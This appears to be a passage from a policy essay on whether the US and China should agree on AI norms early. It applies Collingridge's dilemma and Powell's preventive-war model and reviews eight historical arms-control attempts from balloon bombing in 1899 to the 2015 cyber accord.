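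The same essay also gives an argument for delay. It compares China with the Soviet Union and concludes that credible talks on governing AI must wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. A government that is behind may well suspect that any rule proposed by the leading country would keep it behind. This is a problem for limits on development, but much less of one for rules that restrict both sides equally, whoever is ahead.

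*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes games in which players found agreements easier to reach when they began cooperating early and kept expanding that cooperation, or when they recognized a common threat. This evidence is only suggestive, because players in a game don't have to answer to voters or a Politburo.

### Collingridge's dilemma

When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of the economy and is hard to change. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control.

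The dilemma is as much a warning against acting early as an argument for it, because a government that acts early knows little about what it is governing. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could reverse, correct and adapt as they learned, and he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For a US-China norm, that might mean a fixed date for review or a threshold that the two governments could revise together. Kissinger and Allison likewise expected leaders to revise their early choices repeatedly. But a rule designed for easy revision is also easier to escape, and clear, specific norms tend to last longer than vague ones.

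The dilemma differs by capability. Governments have already seen what frontier models can do to computer networks, so they understand much about AI hacking, but they are losing the ability to control it. They do not know what superintelligence would do, and no such system exists to control.

Technologies become harder to control partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how people and institutions adjust their behavior around a technology until groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct effective control. Collingridge adds competition, long lead times and large scale to the causes.

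Some groups already have a stake in AI's continued development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressing in August 2026 the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. China's plan to spread AI agents through its economy would give millions of users a stake in the technology. But no bank, hospital or army depends on a superintelligence yet, so a rule about such systems would meet less resistance now than after they arrive.

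Companies don't always resist rules, though. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and firms that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Firms might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from rich markets. An established industry could make some standards easier to adopt, especially those that its smaller competitors would struggle to meet, but it would be much less likely to accept a limit on its own products.

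### Talking before a crisis

The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades developing procedures to manage the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues point out that nothing comparable exists for a crisis involving AI more advanced than people. They expect automation to leave leaders less time to decide and machine-generated data to give them more to absorb. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems, and each side could overestimate its chances of winning.

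Without an agreed procedure, officials in such a crisis would have to settle basic matters, such as whom to call and what would count as proof of an accident, when each side had the most reason to suspect a trick. The September agreement on an incident channel reflects this reasoning, but without named staff or alert thresholds, officials would still have to work out much of the procedure during a crisis.

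This argument requires less of the two governments than the other arguments for acting early. They don't need to forecast when AGI will arrive or agree on what it is. Either government can also stop using a channel that proves useless, so setting one up is the kind of reversible decision that Collingridge recommended. But a channel only helps governments that want to avoid a conflict, and some conflicts begin because one government decides it is better to fight now than to wait.

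### Why a state might fight before a rival's breakthrough

War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful bargain should always leave both better off. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why states may fight anyway, even if neither misjudges the other's strength. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain, and it can demand more later. Knowing this, the declining state may prefer to fight a preventive war while it still has a good chance of winning.

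An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year to whoever holds it. Both discount the future by 0.9, so a benefit next year counts for nine-tenths of the same benefit now. Holding the prize forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. A war costs each state 1, and the winner keeps the prize for good. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.5. Next year its rival will make a breakthrough in AI, after which the declining state's chance of winning will be *q*. It fights now if

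0.5/(1 − 0.9) − 1 > 1 + 0.9(10*q* − 1)

The left side, 4, is the value of fighting today, which is an even chance of a prize worth 10, minus the cost of war. The right side is the value of peace. Its first term, 1, is all of this year's prize, the most the rival could hand over now. The expression in brackets, 10*q* − 1, is what the declining state could expect from a war after the breakthrough, and the 0.9 discounts it for the year's delay. The declining state can't count on more than that later, because the stronger rival need only offer enough to make war not worth fighting. Fighting today is therefore better for the declining state than peace when *q* is below 3.9/9, or about 0.43.

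Suppose the breakthrough would cut *q* to 0.2. Peace is then worth at most 1.9 to the declining state, while war today is worth 4. Sharing the prize equally forever would give each state 5, more than either expects from fighting today. The bargain fails because after the breakthrough the rival could expect 0.8 × 10 − 1, or 7, from a war and would no longer settle for 5.

In this example, even a small drop, from 0.5 to just under 0.43, starts a war, partly because the rival later concedes only the minimum. Powell's general condition for war is harder to meet, because there the rival can promise everything except what it could secure by fighting. War is then worthwhile only if *q* falls below about 0.23. In general, the model predicts war when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, the amount the two sides have to divide beyond what each could secure by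 force.

An American breakthrough would make China the declining state, and a surprise Chinese breakthrough would do the same to the United States. Powell also shows that an advantage in striking first works in much the same way, because a state that holds back gives its adversary the chance to strike first.

### What a norm could change

A promise not to exploit a future advantage does not change the numbers in the example. In Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, both states would like such a guarantee but know it will not hold once one of them is dominant. Patell and Guest give two reasons why AI makes the problem worse. The gains from breaking the promise might far exceed any penalty that seems large today, and the people in charge, or their aims, might change once overwhelming power is within reach.

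A norm could still reduce the danger by slowing the shift. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.3 in one year, the rival would have to give it 2.2 that year to prevent a war, which is more than the whole prize, worth 1. If the same fall took four years, in steps of 0.05, the rival would never have to give more than 0.85 in a year. A rule that spread out the arrival of new military capabilities could therefore prevent a war without stopping those capabilities from arriving.

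Disclosure could also help by changing what each government believes. Suppose the declining state is unsure that a breakthrough is coming but thinks one would cut its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.2. By the same arithmetic, it fights only if it puts the probability of the breakthrough above about 22%. Talks that lowered its estimate from 30% to 15% would prevent a war without either country having to give up a model. But honest disclosure of a real breakthrough could raise the estimate.

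Research by Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs supports more openness, within limits. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarizes their argument that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, and that these lead to preventive war only when the rival is uncertain whether a state is making one. If everyone could see the investment, the state would expect an attack and not make it. But this peace depends on the threat of attack, and it requires governments to recognize a dangerous AI project when they see one.

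The most direct remedy is to bargain over power itself. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) adds this option to a model of shifting power and finds that war never occurs, however large or fast the shift. A rising state that gives up some capability now has less to exploit later, so its rival no longer has to trust it. For AI, the capability might be a stock of chips or a planned training run.

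Chadefaux also explains that such bargains can fail because of third parties, domestic politics, or fungibility, meaning that the same resource brings both wealth and power. His basic model assumes that cannons are useful only in war. AI chips also have commercial value, so a country that gave them up would lose income as well as military strength. Other developers might also gain on both countries, and American companies would object. A norm that restricted only specific military uses would require smaller sacrifices, but it would leave the underlying capability in place.

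### What the model leaves out

A nuclear war would cost far more than the war in the example. If war cost the declining state 4 or more, that state would do at least as well by taking this year's prize and nothing afterwards as by fighting, however small *q* became. James Fearon, who contributed to Kreps and colleagues and whose earlier work Powell built on, argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defense against nuclear weapons. If he is right, a country with a secure arsenal could fall far behind in AI without becoming easy to conquer.

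Patell and Guest think an adversary might accept the risk of nuclear escalation if its leaders feared the destruction of their state rather than a bad bargain. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, stresses that leaders' beliefs could matter more than the technology's actual capabilities. He also notes that attackers could keep cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination covert. The model leaves out such attacks because it treats war as a single decisive contest, but they may be a more likely response to a rival's AI project than open war.

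In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell himself notes that models of this kind usually take power as given, although a state that sees a rival gaining can spend more on defense. They also include only two actors, although a third country could change the balance by realigning. The strongest statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics, where parties make their policies harder to reverse when they expect to lose office. He says it is an open question how important the mechanism really is.

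AGI also may not shift power as fast as the argument requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI matches human researchers, it is more likely than not that technology will advance by a century's worth in a decade. But an army still has to turn ideas into equipment and trained units while its opponent adapts. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* concludes for such reasons that first-mover advantages in war are smaller than one might expect, which would weaken the motive for preventive attack.

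Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might fight to secure AGI's advantages or to deny them to rivals. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger remains unclear. The model shows why a general pledge of goodwill would do little to prevent such a war, but it does not show that one is likely.

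### Four phases, from pursuit to possession

Incentives will change as the technology advances. CNAS divides the period into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI. Then one country is about to achieve it, then only that country has it, and finally both have it.

As long as the United States and China are both still pursuing AGI, neither can be sure of winning, so rules that protect the loser appeal somewhat to each. Few interests yet depend on the most advanced systems. This roughly describes the present, though it is unclear how far Beijing is pursuing AGI at all.

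The danger of preventive action is probably greatest when one country is close to achieving advanced AI. The other is then the declining state in Powell's model, and it still has time to act. China Books Review argues that the further behind China believes itself to be, the stronger its incentives for sabotage. In the United States, CNAS recommends that officials rehearse how and when Washington could act to prevent a Chinese AGI, and that they prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first. A norm might be most useful at this stage, but it would be very hard to negotiate, because the leading country would have strong reasons to hide its progress and little wish to accept limits so close to its goal.

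Once only one country has AGI, much depends on how it turns the technology into power. CNAS identifies five mechanisms:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

These would probably work at different speeds. Economic growth might shift the balance over years, leaving room for the gradual concessions in the four-year example, while a sudden military capability could cause the abrupt drop that makes war attractive. Loss of control would threaten the leader as well as its rival, so it is perhaps the best reason for a country with AGI to keep cooperating. Political effects could also hurt the leader, and CNAS urges Washington to cushion AGI's impact on American society to prevent a loss of cohesion.

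When both countries have AGI, each can harm the other and neither has a lead to protect. Bargaining might then resemble nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow, and China Books Review expects credible talks about governance at that point. But by then both countries' economies and armed forces may depend on AGI, and the two countries would first have to get through the more dangerous phases.

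CNAS warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can observe AGI's arrival. A government might not know it had become the declining state, or might wrongly think it had. This is a reason to prefer rules that apply as soon as the governments agree to them over rules that start at a particular phase.

### The case for waiting

Nobody can yet define what the rules would govern. The Dispatch (2025) argues that the debate should begin with humility, because no one knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Some researchers maintain that AGI has already arrived.

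The lack of an agreed definition is a serious problem for any limit on AGI as such, but much less of a problem for rules about particular acts. Officials can promise to report an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, or to keep a person in charge of the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, without agreeing on what AGI means. The Dispatch also favors taking prudent steps now, so humility about the technology doesn't justify inaction.

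An early rule might also fit the wrong technology. A rule written around today's training methods could miss the dangerous systems of 2030 while burdening harmless ones. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes an alternative that depends less on predicting the technology, in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Each country can begin without the other's consent. But resilience at home doesn't help a rival judge whether an incident was an accident, so it would work better alongside a warning channel than in place of one.

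Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that a faster, more transparent race to AGI could be more stable than a slower one, because the greatest danger lies in a long period of ambiguity beforehand, when governments must guess at each other's capabilities and intentions. Miles Brundage, however, argues that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Both may be right, since a short race would leave less time for misjudgment but make an accident more likely. Competitors also have little reason to provide the transparency that Kreps's argument depends on. Her concern about ambiguity supports early disclosure more clearly than speed.

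MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more radical case for delay, leaving most problems to a superintelligence that does what people intend. They agree that this makes sense for some work, but argue that some dangers arrive before the superintelligence could help. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today may achieve little. Later systems might also make agreements easier, since AI negotiators could examine both countries' secrets, report only the deal and then forget what they had seen. But before then, a small group could use less advanced AI to seize a country or a company, and whoever controlled the later superintelligence might not want to restore the balance.

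Dumbacher gives a political reason to expect delay, whether or not delay is wise. The harms of information technology are intangible and its uses ambiguous, so controls seem less urgent to leaders, especially if the controls would require giving up a national advantage.

That advantage is the leader's main reason to wait. A country that expects to win gives up options by accepting rules now, and it may get better terms later. Patell and Guest reply that restraint would serve American interests, because even a war that the United States was likely to win would be extremely costly. They cite times in the Cold War when Washington designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war. They acknowledge that if a rival were convinced that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it, the measures they propose would probably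 not reassure it completely. A rival that still doubts either point is easier to reassure, but a breakthrough may end those doubts.

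## What happened when states tried to restrain earlier new technologies?

States have mostly kept early bans on weapons they could do without. When a technology looked likely to win wars, they usually let the ban lapse, broke it or never agreed to one. Acting early probably helps, but governments also find it easiest to restrict a technology early when they don't need it, so the good record of early bans may be a poor guide to AI. Eight attempts at restraint between 1899 and 2015 illustrate this problem, the last of them negotiated bilaterally by the United States and China.

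### Bombs from balloons, 1899

By 1899, armies had used balloons only on a small scale, and the wind still largely determined where they went. Russia proposed a ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and a peace conference at The Hague adopted one, *Declaration (IV,1)* (1899), which also covered "other new methods of a similar nature". The ban lasted five years and applied only to wars between states that had joined. It provided for no inspections and hardly needed any, since an attack from the air would be obvious to the people bombed.

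Nobody broke the ban during its term. Russia and Japan, which had both joined it, fought each other in 1904 and 1905 without aerial bombing, but neither had aircraft that could have done much damage. China joined only in November 1904, less than ten months before the ban expired, according to the Dutch government's treaty record, *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*.

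By then aircraft were improving, which made many states, especially the great powers, more wary of renewing the promise, according to a note on the *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons* (Schindler and Toman, 1988). A second conference renewed it in 1907, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join, and Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya, and in 1915 German airships began to bomb British towns. Neither country violated the ban, because neither had joined it. The renewed version was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force.

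The 1907 conference also extended an older rule against bombarding undefended towns to cover attacks from the air. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the delegates failed to foresee how weak air defenses would be. Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War, but Hitler did so because he feared retaliation, not out of respect for the law. That restraint collapsed after German crews bombed central London by mistake in August 1940.

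### Submarine warfare, 1936

Submarines were a mature weapon by 1936. German U-boats had sunk thousands of merchant ships in the First World War, and every major navy had studied how they did it. In the 1936 London Protocol, Britain, the United States, France, Italy and Japan affirmed that a submarine must follow the same rules as a surface warship. It could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Germany and the Soviet Union soon joined. The protocol provided for no inspectors, but survivors of a sinking could usually report what had happened.

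The protocol's limits on submarine warfare failed almost as soon as the Second World War began. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a U-boat torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning. The U-boat's captain had acted against orders, but Germany loosened them over the following months. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, because British and American submarines had fought in much the same way.

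The rules took away most of the submarine's value. A submarine relies on concealment, and one that surfaces to give warning is vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, as Germany found when it tried to follow similar rules early in the First World War. Lamberth and Scharre count submarines among the technologies whose development negotiators misjudged. That judgment is fair for the rules in force in 1914 but not for those of 1936, because by then diplomats had twenty years of evidence. A navy could follow the 1936 rules only by giving up its best means of attacking enemy trade, and no navy fighting for survival did so.

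### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and had already used two. The Soviet Union was working urgently on its own. *The Path to AI Arms Control* traces the American plan to control these weapons to a proposal by Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, to share the atomic monopoly with Moscow and London. Dean Acheson, then undersecretary of state, expanded the proposal. Washington would share its nuclear secrets and hand its weapons to a new United Nations authority, and no country could build such weapons or make the material for them on its own.

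The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan in June 1946. Its verification provisions were the most intrusive of the eight cases, since the authority would run or supervise the dangerous plants and send inspectors everywhere. Baruch added that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator.

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, rejected it and proposed that states destroy their bombs first and settle the controls later. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the US and Soviet arsenals eventually held more than 60,000 weapons combined.

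Much of the dispute was over which side would act first. Under the American plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union opened its territory and stopped its own program. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would give up its monopoly in return for a promise that nobody could yet check. Either plan left one country exposed during the transition. Kissinger and Allison attribute the failure to the American plan's demand that leading states subordinate their sovereignty, which probably also contributed. Joseph Stalin wanted a bomb, and it is doubtful that any version of the plan would have stopped him.

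### Nuclear weapons in space, 1967

Both superpowers had been launching satellites for nearly a decade when they concluded the Outer Space Treaty. The United States had exploded a nuclear device about 400 kilometers above the Earth in 1962, but neither country had stationed a bomb in orbit. The treaty's members promised not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the moon or anywhere else in space, and not to build military bases on the moon.

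The Outer Space Treaty has provisions for observing launches and visiting installations on the moon, but none for inspecting what a satellite carries, so each government relied on its own tracking stations and spies.

No country is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in space since the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned it. The Soviet Union tested the limits of the treaty's wording by deploying a missile designed to send its warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed a circuit. The United States decided that this did not break the treaty. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied it, but then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

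The two countries gave up very little by complying. A bomb in orbit would have been more expensive than a land-based missile, less accurate and harder to command, and both countries already had the missiles. The treaty did not restrict those missiles or the spy satellites that both militaries valued.

### Biological weapons, 1972

The United States had spent more than 25 years developing and testing biological weapons when Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969. The Soviet Union had a program too. In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the two countries and many others promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of types or in quantities that had no peaceful justification. Biological weapons already worked by then, but genetic engineering, which offered the prospect of far more dangerous ones, began only in 1973.

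The convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union broke the promise. After signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories and factories within a weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

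Washington thought biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Soviet military leaders saw more promise in biological weapons, especially as genetics advanced, and some apparently doubted that the Americans had stopped developing them. The Soviet work was easy to hide because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. Lamberth and Scharre list the Biological Weapons Convention among the preemptive bans that succeeded. That is reasonable for most of its members, but for about twenty years the convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, the country Washington most wanted to restrain.

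### Multiple warheads, 1969–1972

A MIRV, short for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, lets one missile carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. The United States began testing the technology in 1968 and had it ready to deploy by 1970, before the Soviet Union had started its own tests. Limits on MIRVs were one possible subject of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in 1969.

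The accords of May 1972 froze the number of launchers, allowing the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. They also restricted each country's missile defenses to two sites, with 100 interceptors at each site. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, the higher Soviet ceiling made up for American advantages in accuracy and warheads. The accords did not limit MIRVs or the total number of warheads.

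Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. Flight tests were visible from a distance, and no military would rely on a MIRV (a missile carrying several independently targeted warheads) it had never tested, so a test ban was the practical way to verify limits on MIRVs. The United States proposed banning testing and deployment, with on-site inspections, which would have left it with the only tested design. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment, without inspections, which would have let its engineers catch up on testing while nobody could check the factories.

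Accounts conflict over who was to blame. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes written at the time, says that Moscow's terms amounted to a rejection. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), quotes the memoirs of Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who thought the Nixon administration demanded inspections because it knew Moscow would refuse. Dobrynin recalled Kissinger teasing him for wanting to ban a weapon that only the Americans had. According to Krepon, Washington's conditions were even harsher than Dobrynin remembered and included dismantling early-warning radars. Krepon also writes that the offer served mainly to deflect pressure from Democrats in Congress. An American involved in the talks told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have accepted a test ban, even with the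 United States ahead. He said Kissinger believed Moscow would refuse, but was not sure enough to let the delegation try.

The American lead in warheads didn't last. In June 1972 the White House counted about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones (Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). Kissinger assured senators that month that the lead would hold for the five years of the agreement even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. The Soviets began deploying them in 1974 and were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles.

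MIRVs also made a crisis more dangerous. Suppose it takes two warheads to destroy one silo. With single-warhead missiles, an attacker must use 100 missiles to destroy 50. If every missile on both sides carries three warheads, 100 missiles can destroy 150. The attacker then uses 300 warheads to destroy 450, so each government has a reason to fire first.

American leaders knew much of this beforehand. Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms control agency, warned in 1969 that exempting a weapon would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Kissinger set out the threat to American missiles in a memo to Nixon in July 1970. In 1974 he told reporters he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully", but the memo suggests he had already understood them. He and Nixon wanted to regain nuclear superiority, and they saw MIRVs as an answer to the 200 to 300 new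 missiles Moscow was deploying each year. In 1993 Washington and Moscow signed a treaty banning MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

### Blinding lasers, 1995

Lasers designed to blind soldiers were close to mass production in the early 1990s. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that these weapons would soon go on sale in large numbers and cost no more than an ordinary rifle. A Chinese state company was already advertising one at arms fairs.

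In 1995 the members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed not to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Lasers for measuring distance or aiming weapons remained legal, even if they blinded somebody by accident. The agreement did not provide for inspections. Blinded soldiers would be hard to hide, though a government could claim the blinding was accidental.

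*Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) calls that prohibition by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. Twenty years after the agreement, no member had violated it and no state had used such a laser in an armed conflict.

Sweden proposed a ban on antipersonnel lasers at two UN meetings in 1988, initially without success, according to a document in the ICRC's online casebook. The Red Cross then held four meetings of experts and ran a public campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The experts also appealed to rich countries' self-interest, telling them that their monopoly would last at most 20 or 30 years before terrorists and poorer armies had the lasers too. Human Rights Watch says this argument helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

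Crootof stresses that the militaries gave up little. They understood exactly what the lasers did, and they had substitutes, such as the dazzlers that American troops used in Iraq to blind people temporarily. They could also still use lasers to kill. Crootof calls a rule that permits killing but forbids blinding "morally bizarre", but thinks it makes sense given what states needed.

### Commercial hacking, 2015

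Hacking was already a well-established tool of espionage when the United States and China agreed to limit its use in 2015. In 2013 the American security company Mandiant reported that a group it linked to a Chinese army unit had broken into 141 companies since 2006. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for the commercial benefit of its companies, or knowingly support such theft. The promise did not cover spying for national security. According to the transcript published by the USC US-China Institute, Obama also said that the US government did not engage in this kind of commercial espionage, so by his account only China had anything to give up.

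The accord created a hotline and a ministerial dialogue that was to meet twice a year, but no inspections. To check compliance, each government had to rely on its intelligence agencies and on private companies that investigate break-ins. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, gives the most detailed public measurement. It covers 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served its interests. Of the intrusions, 182 hit American organizations' networks.

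FireEye's monthly count of active intrusions fell from above 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and below five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that Beijing appeared to be keeping its word (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016).

But nearly half of that fall came before July 2015, two months ahead of the accord. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014 and attributes it to several causes. Xi was centralizing the military's hacking units and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private gain. Public reports had exposed Chinese operations. In May 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and in the weeks before Xi's visit the Obama administration signaled that it was preparing sanctions. The accord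 may have contributed, since the count kept falling after it, but the data do not show how much of the decline was due to the accord and how much to the threats that led to it.

The count is also an imperfect measure of compliance. FireEye mostly saw its own customers' networks, and hackers may have become harder to detect. Whether a break-in broke the promise depended on its purpose, which outsiders can rarely observe. Some groups sought navigation software, for example, which could help an army, a company or both. Lawfare noted that the report listed break-ins at semiconductor and other high-technology companies even after the accord. FireEye counted 13 groups still active against companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

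Most later findings were worse for China. *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* (Morrison, 2019) reports that in March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China conducted and supported the theft of trade secrets through hacking. That August, American intelligence official Michael Moss testified that Chinese activity continued, but at volumes "significantly lower" than before the accord. Two months later, the security company CrowdStrike called China the most prolific state-backed hacker of the first half of the year. In December, the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with a global campaign to steal business secrets for a Chinese intelligence service, and American officials accused China of breaking its promise. Morrison points out that the accord's effect is hard to judge because the US government has published no official statistics.

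China therefore seems to have partly kept its promise for two or three years. Its incentives then changed. In 2015 good behavior could prevent sanctions and save a state visit, but by the summer of 2018 the Trump administration was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods anyway. The two governments held the dialogue three times across 2015 and 2016 and once in 2017, and the trade dispute may then have ended it.

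### The record in one table

| Attempt | Maturity at the time | Promise | Means of checking | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon bombing, 1899 | Barely usable | No bombing from the air for five years | Open to view | Kept, then lapsed; most great powers refused to renew | Aircraft became useful |
| Submarine rules, 1936 | Proven in war | No sinking of merchant ships before the crew is safe | Reports from survivors | Broken by all the main submarine powers | Obeying made submarines ineffective |
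| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Used in war; one owner | International control of all atomic weapons | Full international inspection | Never agreed | Neither power would go first |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Feasible but not deployed | No weapons of mass destruction in space | National tracking; no payload inspection | Kept so far as anyone knows | Missiles did the job better |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developed and stockpiled | No development, production or stockpiles | None | Secretly broken by the Soviet Union | Easy to hide; Moscow still wanted the weapons |
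| Multiple warheads in SALT, 1972 | Ready in the United States, untested in the Soviet Union | None | Flight tests were visible | No limit; both countries deployed them | Washington wanted to keep its lead |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Close to mass production | No use or transfer | None | Kept | Narrow rule; good substitutes |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | In wide use | No theft of trade secrets for commercial gain | Intelligence and private investigators | Partly kept for two or three years | Threat of sanctions, which later lost its force |

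### What early timing explains

Governments acted before anyone had fielded the weapon in three of these cases (balloons, orbital bombs and blinding lasers), and nobody is known to have broken those promises while they applied. In the other five, the technology was already in use or ready to deploy. Two of those attempts produced no limit. Of the remaining three, the main submarine powers broke one, the Soviet Union secretly violated another, and China seems to have kept its promise about hacking only for a while.

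The balloon case weakens this seemingly strong evidence for early bans. Of the three technologies that states banned early, only aerial bombing turned out to be valuable. Most of the great powers signed that ban in 1899 because it came early, but they declined to renew it once the technology improved and its value became clear.

The MIRV case is better evidence that delay matters, because the weapon and the two governments stayed the same. In early 1968 neither country had tested a MIRV, so a test ban would have treated them equally. Talks were about to begin when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August, and Washington called them off. By 1970 the United States had a MIRV ready to deploy, and the Pentagon was "passionate" about it, in Krepon's word. Lamberth and Scharre argue more generally that a ban may be easier before armed forces have added a weapon to their arsenals and come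 to rely on it. A chance for agreement can evidently disappear within two years, though nobody knows whether Washington would have taken this one.

Whether one country is ahead of its rival may matter more than how new the technology is. No state had a usable bomber in 1899 or a bomb in orbit in 1967. The atomic bomb in 1946 and the MIRV in 1970 were also new, but in each case only one of the two rivals had the weapon. The leader then had something to lose from a ban, and the other country suspected that any proposal would lock in its inferiority. Frontier AI in 2026 falls somewhere between these cases. The United States and China both have advanced models, but the United States leads and its government intends to keep the lead.

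Negotiators who act early also have to guess how a technology will develop. The Hague conference of 1899 banned poison gas only in projectiles, so the text did not forbid Germany from releasing chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. The same conference banned expanding bullets in war, but police forces now use them because they are less likely to pass through a target and hit a bystander. The negotiators of 1995 avoided this problem by banning lasers based on their intended purpose rather than their power.

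A limit on the computing used to train AI would be easy to measure but could age as badly as the ban on gas projectiles. A rule about AI's purpose would last longer as methods changed, but it would invite the disputes over intent that made the 2015 accord so hard to judge.

### Bans on weapons nobody needed

Suppose states face 20 new weapons, ten valuable and ten useless. They will keep any ban on a useless weapon and break any ban on a valuable one, no matter when they sign it. Useless weapons are easier to ban, so the early bans cover nine useless weapons and one valuable one, and the later bans cover the other ten. Then 90% of the early bans survive and only 10% of the later ones do, even though timing has no effect on whether a ban survives.

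A similar selection bias probably affects the real record. The space treaty and the laser ban both covered weapons with good substitutes. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states have largely given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are far more useful to them. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often when the weapon is not especially valuable.

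A list of treaties also leaves out proposed bans that nobody signed. If Sweden's 1988 proposal had led nowhere, few people would now count lasers as a failed attempt at an early ban. There may be many such failed proposals, and counting them would lower the success rate. Eight well-known cases are too few for statistics anyway, and they are well known partly because they turned out so well or so badly.

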